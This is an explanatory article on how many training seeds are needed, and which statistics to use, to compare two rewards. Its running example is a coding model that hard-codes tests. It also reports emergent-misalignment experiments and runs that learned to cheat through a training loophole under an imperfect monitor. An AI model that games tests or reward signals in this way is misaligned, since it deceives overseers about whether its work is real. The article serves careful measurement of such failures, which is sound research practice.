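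In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) measured test noise and variation between seeds separately. He trained two kinds of agent to pick up a red ball in a small grid world, one with memory and one without, using 30 seeds each. He then tested every agent three more times on the same 64 maps. Test noise accounted for about 25% of the variation in the gap between the two kinds of agent, and most of the rest was real variation between seeds, which further testing cannot reduce.

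Test noise mattered more for a yes/no verdict on whether an agent had "acquired" the task. The verdict required two consecutive scores above a threshold during training, each from only 32 episodes. Repeating those tests with the same weights changed the verdict for 8 of the 30 agents with memory, and test noise accounted for 76% of the variation. More episodes help in such a case, so a developer who sorts runs into failures and successes should test each model on enough episodes to place it clearly on one side of the threshold.

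### Why one pair can't reveal its own uncertainty

The interval of ±56 points relied on knowing that the standard deviation between runs was 20 points. You can't estimate that standard deviation from a single pair, because each arm has only one run.

Medical researchers know this problem from trials that assign whole hospitals to treatments. Jamshidi-Naeini, Golzarri-Arroyo and colleagues (2023), in *Only one cluster per condition is an invalid design*, criticise a trial of a therapy for older adults with depression in Thailand. One hospital offered the therapy in addition to usual care, another offered usual care alone, and each recruited 41 patients. Any difference between the groups could have come from the therapy or from the hospitals. The number of degrees of freedom, the independent pieces of information left for estimating the variation between hospitals, is the number of hospitals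 minus two. Here that is zero, and recruiting more patients would not change it. In a retraining comparison, runs correspond to hospitals and test episodes to patients.

*Signal and Noise* (2025) notes that training many large language models with different seeds is too expensive, and proposes using the variation in scores among the last few checkpoints of one run instead. That may be a reasonable stand-in for small fluctuations in benchmark scores. But those checkpoints share a seed and a training history. If the model learned to cheat early in the run, its last checkpoints will probably all cheat, and they won't show whether another seed would have led to an honest model.

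### Claims about a model and claims about a procedure

The narrow interval of ±4 points correctly describes the difference between these two particular models, but the developer wants to compare the two rewards. Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, distinguish a model, which is one specific set of weights, from a learning approach, which is the whole set-up that produced it. A significance test on two models does not show whether one approach is better.

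They showed how often this confusion leads to a wrong conclusion by comparing an approach with itself. For each of seven language tasks, such as finding the names of people and places in a text, they trained 100,000 networks that differed only in their random numbers. They labelled half "approach A" and half as a supposedly different approach, and compared the networks in pairs. Because the two approaches were identical, about 5% of pairs should have differed significantly if the test had measured differences between approaches. The actual rate was 10.7% to 34.5%, depending on the task. Under the variance formula, we would expect a rate of 34.5% if between-run variance were a little over three times the variance from the test set.

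Training many networks and keeping the best did not solve the problem. When Reimers and Gurevych compared the best of 50 networks from each side, chosen using separate data, between 9.4% and 29.1% of comparisons were still significant. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) used 693 runs of unchanged code on a benchmark for training language models quickly. It estimated that a check using one seed would accept about one in seven useless changes, even though the check accepted only improvements above a minimum size.

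In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) draw the same distinction between an "artifact", one trained model, and the "procedure" that created it. Much research on BERT had used the single copy that Google released, so it was unclear which findings were about BERT's design and which were about that copy. Sellam and colleagues pretrained 25 new copies that differed only in their initial weights and the order of the training data.

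Their main example tests gender bias in models trained, from each copy, to work out whom a pronoun refers to. They measured how closely the models' gender leanings for 60 occupations followed the real gender balance of those jobs, where a correlation of 0 would mean no bias. Accuracy was steady across the copies (62.6% ± 1.2 points), but the bias correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. A researcher with one copy could have reported almost no bias or strong bias, depending on the copy.

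Sellam and colleagues then continued training each copy on text in which they had randomly swapped gendered pronouns. Afterwards, the correlation ranged from about 0.0 to 0.4, which overlaps with the earlier range, so comparing one original copy with one retrained copy from a different seed could have suggested that the treatment increased bias. Across all 25 copies, the average fell from 0.423 to 0.261 (p = 0.001), which is evidence that the treatment reduces bias on this measure.

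They also tested whether pretraining from scratch on the swapped text worked better than adding it at the end. The average correlation was 0.064 lower, but the difference was not significant when they allowed for chance in both the seeds and the choice of occupations (p = 0.132). The evidence would have looked stronger if they had allowed only for the seeds (p = 0.005) or only for the occupations (p = 0.053).

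### When groups of runs differ by chance

Even averages of several runs can mislead. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, ran the reinforcement learning algorithm TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, a benchmark in which a simulated two-legged robot learns to run. They changed only the random seed between runs. They then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a t-test averaged over all of training gave p = 0.0016.

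An earlier paper, *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017), reports the same demonstration for TRPO and a second algorithm, DDPG. The demonstration was meant to find out whether such a split was possible, and neither paper reports how often a random split would look so different. When an algorithm is compared with itself, a valid test should give a p-value that small only about once in 600 comparisons. The demonstration therefore shows that five runs per group can mislead, but not how often they do.

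*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) uses a similar example to teach statistics. It compares "Algo1" and "Algo2", each run five times on HalfCheetah, and a test finds a significant difference (p = 0.031) even though the two have the same true performance. According to the variance formula, the difference between two single runs has five times the variance of the difference between two averages of five runs, so one pair is much less reliable than either of these examples.

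### What one pair does establish

One pair of runs gives solid evidence about the two models themselves. If one model hard-codes 41% of 1,000 new tasks and the other 2%, the first clearly hard-codes more on tasks of that kind. A developer who only needs to choose which of the two to release doesn't have to do any more training runs.

A single run can also prove that something is possible. If a model trained with the intended reward hard-codes on a large share of tasks, the proxy reward is not necessary for the failure. If a model trained with the proxy reward doesn't hard-code, the proxy reward is not enough to guarantee it. One seed is enough for either conclusion, but not to estimate how common the behaviour is. If a planned run fails, the failure rate is unlikely to be below 5%, because at such a rate a run would fail less than one time in 20. By the same reasoning, a run that succeeds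 is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%, so one good model is weak evidence that the new reward is safe.

One pair can also reveal a large effect if the developer already knows that runs vary little. If the standard deviation between runs were 2 points instead of 20, the interval in the worked example would shrink from ±56 points to about ±7, and a 40-point difference would be convincing. In *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025), for example, researchers compared two versions of a half-billion-parameter model, then trained both again with two more seeds. The original runs' pass rates were within 0.15 percentage points of the average of the new ones, while the two versions differed by 4.2 to 5.0 points. The original pair had given the right answer, but the researchers could confirm this only by training more.

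The size of an effect is harder to establish than its direction. In Reveron-Fonseca's experiment, the agent with memory did better in 29 of 30 pairs and tied in the other, so almost any single pair would have shown which kind of agent was better. But its advantage, which averaged 25 points, ranged from 17 to 42 in his three pilot pairs alone.

Researchers have to estimate the variance from earlier runs that measured the same behaviour under similar training. Steady scores on an ordinary test don't show that the behaviour is steady too, since McCoy and colleagues' 100 models scored about the same on ordinary sentences but very differently on the stress test. A new reward can also change the variance, as it did in *Steering RL Training*, where the seed mattered little until the researchers added an imperfect monitor.

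## How should the effect of a reward be measured across runs?

To account for chance, a comparison needs several runs in each arm. Suppose the developer of the coding model trains ten models with the proxy reward and ten with the intended reward, then tests all twenty on the same 500 new tasks. To estimate the reward's effect from the resulting 10,000 programs, the developer has to decide what to measure in each model, how to summarise each arm and how to express the uncertainty. Different reasonable choices can lead to opposite conclusions, so the developer should make these decisions before seeing any results.

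### Measure competence separately

If a model has lost the ability to program and most of its programs crash, its hard-coding rate will be low, and it will look better than a capable model that sometimes hard-codes. Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured the competence of their maze agents to avoid the same problem.

Here are invented results for two models.

| | Honest programs | Hard-coded programs | Programs that don't run |
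|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Model B | 5% | 10% | 85% |

Model B hard-codes on fewer tasks than model A, but it hard-codes two thirds of its working programs, compared with one third for A. Neither figure is enough alone. The share of all tasks makes B look safe because B writes fewer working programs. The share of working programs compares the models on different tasks, since B may produce a working program only where hard-coding is easy.

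The developer can measure competence more cleanly by giving each model the same new tasks with the visible tests removed from the prompt, so that there is nothing to hard-code, and counting how many programs pass the hidden tests. A run that falls below a minimum set in advance then counts as incompetent, a third outcome besides failure and success. Dropping incompetent runs could bias the comparison between rewards. If the intended reward were harder to learn from and half its runs were incompetent, dropping them would compare all the proxy runs with only the better half of the intended runs.

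Schreiber and Goldstein also measured competence separately from alignment. They scored how secure each model's code was on held-out examples and defined

task progress = 100 × (initial score − current score) / (initial score − final score)

Measuring progress as a percentage relative to a run's own final checkpoint works for following one run over time. It can't show whether two runs are equally competent, because every run reaches 100% at its final checkpoint, however little it learned.

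### Compute one number per run

The developer should reduce each run to one number, such as its hard-coding rate on the 500 tasks, and compare the ten numbers from one arm with the ten from the other. Pooling the programs would treat the 5,000 in each arm as independent, although they come from only ten models.

The usual test for such a comparison is Welch's t-test. It divides the difference between the two averages by its standard error:

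t = (mean of arm 1 − mean of arm 2) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here n is the number of runs in an arm and s² is the variance of their numbers, which already includes both between-run variance and within-run noise. The test also allows the arms to have different variances, which can happen if the reward affects the variance.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, simulated thousands of comparisons to see how six statistical tests perform when results across runs don't follow a bell curve. They recommend Welch's test as the most reliable, but when one arm's distribution was skewed, it gave false positives about 10% of the time instead of the intended 5%, regardless of the number of runs. With two-peaked distributions, the false positive rate exceeded 5% only when there were fewer than ten runs per arm. They suggest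 requiring p < 0.01 when in doubt.

### Look at the distribution before averaging

An average can be a value that almost never occurs. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Tosch and colleagues (2019) trained agents with three reinforcement learning algorithms on five Atari games, using ten seeds each, and had every trained agent play 100 games. On Qbert, the agents trained with the A2C algorithm averaged 2,425 points, which was among their least common scores because the scores clustered around two other values.

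Scores can form two clusters because each agent's scores vary or because agents differ from one another. In the Qbert results, individual agents sometimes scored low and sometimes high. On Space Invaders, agents trained with another algorithm, PPO, formed two clusters only when Clary and colleagues combined all the seeds. An average hard-coding rate of 30% could mean that every model hard-codes on about 30% of tasks, or that three models in ten hard-code on nearly every task. In the first case, any model the developer releases will have the problem, while in the second, most models are fine and a test before release would catch the bad ones.

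Clary and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the whole distribution of scores for several seeds. They point out that playing more games with a trained agent takes far less compute than training another. That is a good reason to measure each agent's scores thoroughly but, by the variance formula above, more test episodes can't make up for too few runs.

### Four summaries of the same runs

With ten runs per arm, the developer can print every run's hard-coding rate. These numbers are invented, and the proxy arm has two peaks.

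| Arm | Hard-coding rate of each run, lowest to highest (%) |
|---|---|
| Proxy reward | 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 80, 93 |
| Intended reward | 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 |

The difference in means estimates the effect of the reward as defined in the first section. The run failure rate is the share of runs that meet a criterion, here hard-coding on more than 20% of tasks.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, propose two more. The interquartile mean drops the lowest quarter and the highest quarter of the runs and averages the rest. A quarter of ten runs is two and a half, so the usual software drops two at each end. The probability of improvement is the chance that a random run from one arm scores higher than a random run from the other. To estimate it, one compares each of the n runs x in the first arm with each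 of the k runs y in the second:

P(X > Y) = (1/(n·k)) × sum over all pairs of S(x, y)

where S is 1 if x is larger, 0.5 if they tie, and 0 if y is larger. In this example a higher score is worse.

| Summary | Proxy reward | Intended reward | Arm that looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 19% | 6.5% | Proxy |
| Run failure rate | 20% | 0% | Proxy |
| Interquartile mean | 2.5% | 6.5% | Intended |
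| Chance that a run hard-codes more than a run from the other arm | 20% | 80% | Intended |

A typical proxy run hard-codes less than any intended run, but one proxy run in five fails badly. The mean and the run failure rate reflect these failures, while the interquartile mean discards them. The probability of improvement counts a run that hard-codes on 93% of tasks the same as one that hard-codes on 10%.

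Agarwal and colleagues had good reason to trim extreme values, because reinforcement learning researchers usually combine scores from dozens of games, and one game can dominate the average. In the game James Bond, two algorithms scored more than 50 times as high as an average human, on a scale where random play scores 0. The median avoids this problem but is unstable. Agarwal and colleagues ran several algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games and found that the median needed 50 to 100 runs to settle, while the interquartile mean needed far fewer. The ranking of eight algorithms on 55 games also depended on which summary they used.

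In a benchmark of many games, an extreme score is usually a quirk of one game. In a retraining comparison, the extreme runs may show the failure the developer is looking for. The interquartile mean drops the top and bottom quarters of runs, so it can miss any failure that affects less than a quarter of them. The difference in means is therefore a better main result here, reported with the run failure rate and the individual value for every run.

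The choice of summary also affects significance. On these numbers, the Mann–Whitney test, which uses the same pairwise comparison as the probability of improvement, gives p ≈ 0.025 in favour of the proxy reward. Welch's test on the means gives p ≈ 0.30 in the other direction, with a 95% interval for the difference of −13 to +38 points. A developer who ran only the Mann–Whitney test could report that the proxy reward significantly reduces hard-coding. Colas and colleagues warn against this test when the two arms' distributions have different shapes, because in their simulations it often found differences between arms with the same median.

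### Intervals from resampling

Agarwal and colleagues advise against reporting only whether a result is significant and recommend intervals instead. One common way to calculate an interval is the bootstrap, which imitates repeating the experiment by drawing new samples from the data already collected. For the coding model, it would work like this:

1. Draw ten runs at random from the ten proxy runs, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Do the same for the intended runs.
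2. Draw 500 tasks from the 500 in the same way, and use this one set of tasks for every run drawn.
3. Recalculate each run's hard-coding rate on those tasks, then the difference between the arms.
4. Repeat all this 10,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

Drawing runs (step 1) imitates training with other seeds. Drawing tasks (step 2) imitates testing on other tasks of the same kind, and shows whether the effect depends on a few tasks. Every run has to use the same draw of tasks because every model attempted the same tasks. If each model had received its own random tasks, step 2 would be unnecessary, since the spread between the runs' rates would already include the noise from the choice of tasks. Leaving out step 1 would be a serious mistake because the interval would ignore the variation between seeds.

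Agarwal and colleagues' bootstrap resamples runs separately for each game and keeps the games fixed. They also tried resampling the games, which gave much wider intervals because performance varies so much between games. Those wider intervals reflect uncertainty about how well an algorithm would do on similar games, rather than on these exact games.

The bootstrap works badly with few runs, because a small sample poorly represents all the runs that the training procedure could produce. Colas and colleagues advise against ever using it to test a difference with fewer than 50 runs per arm. Agarwal and colleagues found that it gave good intervals with about ten runs per game, but only for summaries that combined 26 games. For the average score in a single game, 30 runs were often too few. A retraining comparison that measures one behaviour is more like the single-game case.

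In the invented example, if 20% of all proxy runs are disasters, a sample of ten has about an 11% chance of containing none. Resampling can't produce a kind of run that the sample doesn't include, so the interval would be misleadingly narrow.

### A mixed-effects model

A mixed-effects model analyses the individual programs but includes the runs in its equation. For run j and task k, it could be

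log-odds of hard-coding = μ + β × proxy(j) + u(j) + v(k)

The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)), and proxy(j) is 1 if run j used the proxy reward and 0 otherwise. The coefficient β is the effect of the reward. The random amount u(j) raises or lowers hard-coding on all tasks in run j, and v(k) does the same for task k across all runs. The fitting program estimates β along with the variances of u and v. If the effect may differ between tasks, the developer can add a term that lets β vary by task.

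This model handles missing data and unequal numbers of tasks well, and it estimates the between-run variance as the variance of u. But it usually assumes that u follows a bell curve, which is wrong when the run results have two peaks. With only a few runs, the fitting software may estimate the variance of u as zero, and the model then treats all the programs as independent. β is also on the log-odds scale, so the developer has to convert it to percentage points. When every model attempts the same number of tasks, Welch's test on one number per run is simpler and works almost as well.

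### A second look at the emergent misalignment results

Schreiber and Goldstein's results give each model two gaps in alignment score between its secure-code and insecure-code versions, one per seed. The question is what the average gap would be over all seeds. For two gaps g₁ and g₂, the 95% interval based on the t distribution is

(g₁ + g₂)/2 ± 12.7 × |g₁ − g₂|/2

The multiplier is so large because two gaps give very little information about how much the gaps vary. With ten seeds it would be 2.3.

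| Model | Gap, seed 100 | Gap, seed 200 | Average | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 | 3.74 | −4.9 to +12.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 | 1.12 | −0.1 to +2.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 | 2.29 | 1.82 | −4.2 to +7.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06 | 1.53 | −5.3 to +8.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0.67 | −3.5 to +4.9 |

Every interval includes zero, even for DeepSeek-V3.1, where the gaps were largest. With two seeds, the interval excludes zero only if the larger gap is at most about 1.17 times the smaller, and none of the 11 models with two results meets that condition. The upper limit for DeepSeek-V3.1 is also impossible, since the alignment scale runs from 0 to 10. Two seeds are too few for a method that estimates the variation from the same two results, so these intervals are not evidence that insecure code is harmless.

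A bootstrap of the two DeepSeek-V3.1 gaps would give an interval of 3.06 to 4.42. Such an interval cannot extend beyond the two observed values, and the gaps from two random seeds fall on opposite sides of the true median only half the time. An interval made this way and labelled 95% would therefore contain the true median about 50% of the time.

Pooling the pairs of results from all 11 models gives a better estimate of the variation between seeds, provided the gap varies equally between seeds in every model. Under that assumption, the standard deviation of the gap is about 0.53, and the interval for each model is its average ± 0.8, which excludes zero for the first four models in the table. However, the assumption is doubtful, because the difference between seeds ranged from 0.04 points in one model to 1.36 in another. The assumption would also imply that insecure code made GPT-OSS-20B significantly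 better aligned.

Schreiber and Goldstein's own asterisks come from a different calculation. For each seed, they ran Welch's test on the scores of individual responses from one secure-code model and one insecure-code model. A significant result is good evidence that the difference between those two models isn't just due to chance in sampling responses. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B had significant results with both seeds, so the effect appeared in two attempts out of two, but we can't infer from the test what a third seed would show. When they corrected for having run 23 tests, six of the seven significant results remained significant, but this correction doesn't account for variation between seeds either.

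The published p-values also allow a rough check of whether the seeds really differed. For Llama-3.1-70B with seed 100, a gap of 0.99 with p = 0.051 implies a standard error of about 0.51. If the standard error for seed 200 was similar, the two gaps differ by about 1.5 standard errors (p ≈ 0.14), so noise in the test could explain why only one has an asterisk. The clearest difference is in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, whose gaps of 0.33 and −0.37 differ by 2.8 standard errors (p ≈ 0.005), though one such result among 11 models is only moderately strong evidence.

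The same arithmetic gives a standard error of about 1.06 for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base with seed 100, six times that of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. If the scores were about equally spread out, that would mean roughly 20 usable responses instead of 720. One possible reason is that Schreiber and Goldstein excluded responses labelled as code, which a base model fine-tuned on code may produce often. If so, the comparison covers only the minority of responses that were not code, and the two models compared may have produced different numbers of them.

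### The stopping step

Models change during training, so the size of an effect depends on when the developer measures it. Choosing the checkpoint with the most striking result inflates the effect. If the noise in each checkpoint's score has a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest of ten independent scores will be about 4.6 points too high on average. This raises the score of a noisier arm more, so it can create a difference between two arms that are equally good.

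Agarwal and colleagues found a published comparison that scored two algorithms by different rules. The paper that introduced CURL reported the algorithm's best result from ten evaluations during training and concluded that CURL beat an earlier algorithm, DER. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by the same rule, it did far better than the published CURL result. Under equal conditions, DER was probably the better algorithm.

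Schreiber and Goldstein's method for choosing a stopping step has a related weakness. They worked backwards from the final checkpoint and called a checkpoint safe as soon as the gap between the two models was no longer significant. A noisy test with few responses finds fewer significant gaps, so it would make more checkpoints look safe under this rule. A developer who selects a checkpoint this way should test it again on new prompts.

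The simplest approach is to choose one training step in advance, compare the arms at that step, and also show the results over the whole of training. Colas and colleagues explain how to test a whole curve. Suppose the developer compares the arms at 100 checkpoints and declares a difference if more than 50 comparisons are significant. If there is no real difference, 100 tests at level α produce 100α false positives on average, so more than 50 can occur in at most a fraction 2α of experiments. Testing each checkpoint at 2.5% therefore keeps the overall error rate below 5%, even though results at neighbouring checkpoints are correlated.

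### The failure criterion

A threshold for failure turns a range of behaviour into a yes or no, and its position can reverse the result. The invented runs from the two arms give these counts:

| A run fails if it hard-codes on more than | Proxy runs that fail | Intended runs that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of tasks | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 5% of tasks | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| 20% of tasks | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
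| 90% of tasks | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

A developer who chose the threshold after seeing the results could support either conclusion. Agarwal and colleagues recommend plotting the share of runs above each possible threshold. The run failure rate is one point on this curve, and the area under the curve is the mean. If one arm's curve lies above the other's everywhere, the conclusion doesn't depend on the threshold, but here the curves cross.

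Schreiber and Goldstein similarly compared the average alignment score across individual responses with the share of responses that scored below 3, and both measures led to the same conclusion in all 23 comparisons.

### The judge

A language model often decides whether a program is hard-coded or a response is misaligned, and it makes mistakes. The rate that the developer measures is

measured rate = true rate × detection rate + (1 − true rate) × false alarm rate

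Suppose the judge detects 90% of hard-coded programs and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. If the true hard-coding rates in the two arms are 30% and 10%, the measured rates are 30.5% and 13.5%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 17. Error rates that are the same in both arms make an effect look smaller, while error rates that differ between arms can create an apparent effect. For example, if both arms hard-code on 10% of tasks, but one has learned a style that makes the judge flag 15% of its honest programs, the measured rates are 13.5% and 22.5%.

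Schreiber and Goldstein asked two judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, to score the same 100 responses. Their scores differed by 2.27 points on average, more than the average gap for any of the open models except DeepSeek-V3.1. The difference between responses from secure-code and insecure-code models in this sample was about twice as large with Claude (1.04 points) as with GPT-4.1-mini (0.54). Neither figure estimates the effect, because the sample mixed models with and without emergent misalignment, but the discrepancy between them comes from the judges, since the responses were the same.

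Claude gave the same score on all three repeats for 94 of the 100 responses, so the judge is consistent, but it could still be wrong. To check for errors that differ between arms, the developer can label a random sample of programs from each arm by hand, without knowing which arm they came from, and calculate the judge's detection and false alarm rates for each arm.

### The test prompts

Effects differ greatly between sets of prompts. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the GPT-4o experiment, the model trained on insecure code scored 11.7 points worse than the one trained on secure code on the eight questions the original researchers had selected, but 6.5 points worse on the 48 chosen in advance. Among the eight, the gap ranged from 2 points for a question about a husband to 32 points for "What is your wish?"

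Testing on many sets of prompts also makes false positives more likely. If the reward has no effect and the developer tests it on ten independent sets at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result is about 40%. The Bonferroni correction, which Colas and colleagues describe, divides the level by the number of tests, so the p-value for each set would have to be below 0.5%. This makes real effects harder to detect, but a developer can avoid most of the loss of power by naming one main set in advance and treating the others as exploratory.

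### Noise in the evaluation itself

The settings of a test can change a model's score even when the model and the questions stay the same. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine already trained language models on mathematics problems 20 times each, changing only the seed that controls how a model samples its answers. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems worth 3.3 percentage points each, accuracy varied by up to 15 points between repeats.

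This noise was enough to explain several published gains. One group had used reinforcement learning to train three versions of a small DeepSeek model, called Open-RS, and reported improvements of 10–15% on several benchmarks. When Hochlehnert and colleagues averaged ten repeats on AIME'24, the original model scored 28.7% and the three versions scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%. Another model, DeepScaleR, scored 37.0% and kept its advantage on most of the other benchmarks, so averaging over repeats could still detect a real improvement.

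One recommendation for small benchmarks is to repeat the evaluation at least ten times. This reduces the noise from sampling answers, but on a 30-problem benchmark every repeat uses the same problems and the same model weights. The repeats therefore don't show how the model would do on other problems, or how another training run would turn out.

Hardware and software also affected the scores. The same model's accuracy on AIME'24 varied by up to 8% between five computer clusters, and another model scored 22.2% with one evaluation program and 17.7% with another. If a developer tested the proxy arm on one cluster and the intended arm on another, a difference between the clusters would look like an effect of the reward. Hochlehnert and colleagues also found that scores changed a lot with temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are, and advise researchers to tune it separately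 for each model. That makes sense for measuring how well each model can perform, but to compare how often two arms misbehave, the developer should use the same settings for both, ideally those that users will have.

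## How many seeds does a comparison need?

The number of seeds depends on how big an effect the developer wants to detect, how much results vary between seeds, and how often the developer is willing to be wrong.

A comparison can produce a false positive, where the result is significant although the reward has no effect, or a false negative, where the reward has an effect but the test misses it. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of a false positive, called the significance level or α. The probability of a false negative is β. Statistical power, 1 − β, is the probability that the experiment detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. The usual target is 80%, which leaves a 20% chance of missing an effect of that size.

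Power depends on the effect size, which compares the difference between the arms with the spread of runs within an arm:

d = (average of arm 1 − average of arm 2) / standard deviation between runs

If the proxy reward raises the hard-coding rate by 20 points and the standard deviation between runs is also 20 points, d is 1. If the standard deviation were 5 points, d would be 4, and the same increase would be much easier to detect. The standard deviation is calculated from the measured rates, so it includes test noise.

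Low power also makes positive results less believable. Suppose half of the reward changes that developers test have a real effect of d = 1 and the other half do nothing. With 80% power, 94% of the significant results are real. With three runs per arm, power is only about 12%, and only 70% of the significant results are real. Those real results would also overstate the effect, about twofold on average with a t-test, because with so few runs only an unusually large difference reaches significance.

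### The formula for runs per arm

With n runs per arm and a standard deviation of σ, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). A test at the 5% level gives a significant result if the measured difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors further out, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. So the true difference must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, which gives

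n = 2 (z_α/2 + z_β)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

where z_α/2 is the 1.96 and z_β is the 0.84. The formula treats σ as known. A t-test has to estimate it from the same runs and needs slightly more of them.

| Effect size d | Difference if σ is 20 points | Runs per arm, formula | Runs per arm, exact t-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 points | 63 | 64 |
| 1 | 20 points | 16 | 17 |
| 2 | 40 points | 4 | 6 |

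Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of runs required. Raising the power from 80% to 90% adds about a third, and lowering the significance level from 5% to 1% adds about half. These figures assume that the two arms are independent; correlated arms can require fewer runs.

If the arms vary by different amounts, σ₁ and σ₂, the formula becomes

n = 2.80² × (σ₁² + σ₂²) / difference²

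In the invented results from the previous section, two of the ten proxy runs hard-coded on 80% or more of the tasks and the rest on almost none. The standard deviation was about 36 points in the proxy arm and 1.6 in the intended arm, and the averages differed by 12.5 points. Detecting that difference would take about 65 runs per arm. Nearly all the noise comes from the proxy arm, so 67 proxy runs and 3 intended runs would give about the same power with roughly half as many runs in total. But three runs would be a poor check on whether the intended reward also occasionally leads to heavy hard-coding.

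### What three, five or ten runs can detect

In 2019, Colas and colleagues simulated this by drawing pairs of samples from known distributions 10,000 times and counting how often each test gave a significant result. The table shows the power of Welch's t-test when both arms follow bell curves with the same spread.

| Runs per arm | d = 0.5 | d = 1 | d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 5% | 11% |
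| 3 | 5% | 12% | 37% |
| 5 | 9% | 27% | 77% |
| 10 | 19% | 55% | 99% |

With two or three runs per arm, Welch's test has almost no chance of detecting a moderate effect. The ordinary t-test, which assumes that both arms vary equally, did somewhat better at this sample size, with 47% power for three runs per arm and d = 2. The Mann–Whitney test never gave a significant result with three runs per arm, however large the effect, because the lowest p-value the exact test can give at that size is 0.10. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* compared two versions of a model with three runs each and got this p-value even though every run of one version beat every run of the other on every measure.

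With small samples, the bootstrap gives significant results far too often when there is no difference, so its apparent power advantage over Welch's test is not real. For d = 0.5 and three runs, it gave a significant result 23% of the time, compared with 5% for Welch's test. Colas and colleagues measured the problem on real data in 2018 by repeatedly drawing two random groups from 42 runs of one reinforcement learning algorithm and comparing them. With five runs per group, the bootstrap wrongly found a difference about 10% of the time and Welch's test slightly more than 5%.

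The 2018 paper set the minimum for using the bootstrap at 20 runs, and the 2019 paper raised it to the 50 mentioned earlier. The 2019 paper also gives rules of thumb for 80% power: about 100 runs per arm for d = 0.5, 20 for d = 1, and 5 to 10 for d = 2. The first figure is higher than the 64 in the table above because its simulations covered 50 runs (69% power) and 100 runs (94%) but nothing in between.

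They tried the same calculation on two real algorithms, SAC and TD3, running each 192 times on the HalfCheetah benchmark. SAC was better by 0.93 standard deviations, which they estimate would take 10 to 15 runs per algorithm to detect. The formula gives about 20, which is safer because in their own simulation, ten runs had only 55% power to detect a slightly larger effect.

### When each run only passes or fails

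Sometimes it makes sense to score each run as pass or fail, for example when most models hard-code on either almost no tasks or almost all of them. Fisher's exact test can then compare the number of failures in the two arms. Suppose all three proxy runs fail and all three intended runs pass, which is the strongest possible result with three runs per arm. If the reward has no effect, all 20 ways to choose which three of the six runs fail are equally likely. One puts every failure in the proxy arm and another puts every failure in the intended arm, so the two-sided p-value is 2/20 = 0.10. Three runs per arm can therefore never give a significant result at the 5% level. Complete separation gives p = 0.029 with four runs per arm and 0.008 with five.

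A developer who committed in advance to testing only whether the proxy reward is worse would get p = 0.05 from three runs. But that test would ignore evidence that the intended reward is worse, which the developer would also want to know.

Even when a significant result is possible, it may be unlikely. The table gives the power of Fisher's test for a smaller effect and for the large effect in the earlier example, where 80% of proxy runs and 10% of intended runs fail.

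| Runs per arm | Power, 80% against 10% | Power, 30% against 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 27% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 54% | 2% |
| 10 | 84% | 6% |

Nine runs per arm are enough to detect the large effect with 80% power. For two failure rates p₁ and p₂ with average p̄, the usual formula is

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

To compare rates of 30% and 10%, the formula gives 62 runs per arm. Fisher's test is stricter than the test the formula is based on, and needs a little over 70.

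Comparing rates instead of verdicts can give much stronger evidence from the same runs. *Steering RL Training* reports that the three runs with the loophole open cheated on about 79% of new problems, and the three with it closed on about 0%. Comparing those six runs by verdict gives p = 0.10. If the cheating rates of the three open-loophole runs had a standard deviation of 5 points, Welch's test on the rates would give p ≈ 0.001. Rates are therefore the better choice when runs within an arm are similar, but most of the advantage disappears when the runs form two clusters, because the standard deviation is then much larger.

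### When no run fails

Suppose every run with the intended reward succeeds. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs, none of which fail | Failure rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

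*Steering RL Training* reports that none of three runs learned to cheat under one of its countermeasures, but the countermeasure could still fail in more than half of all runs.

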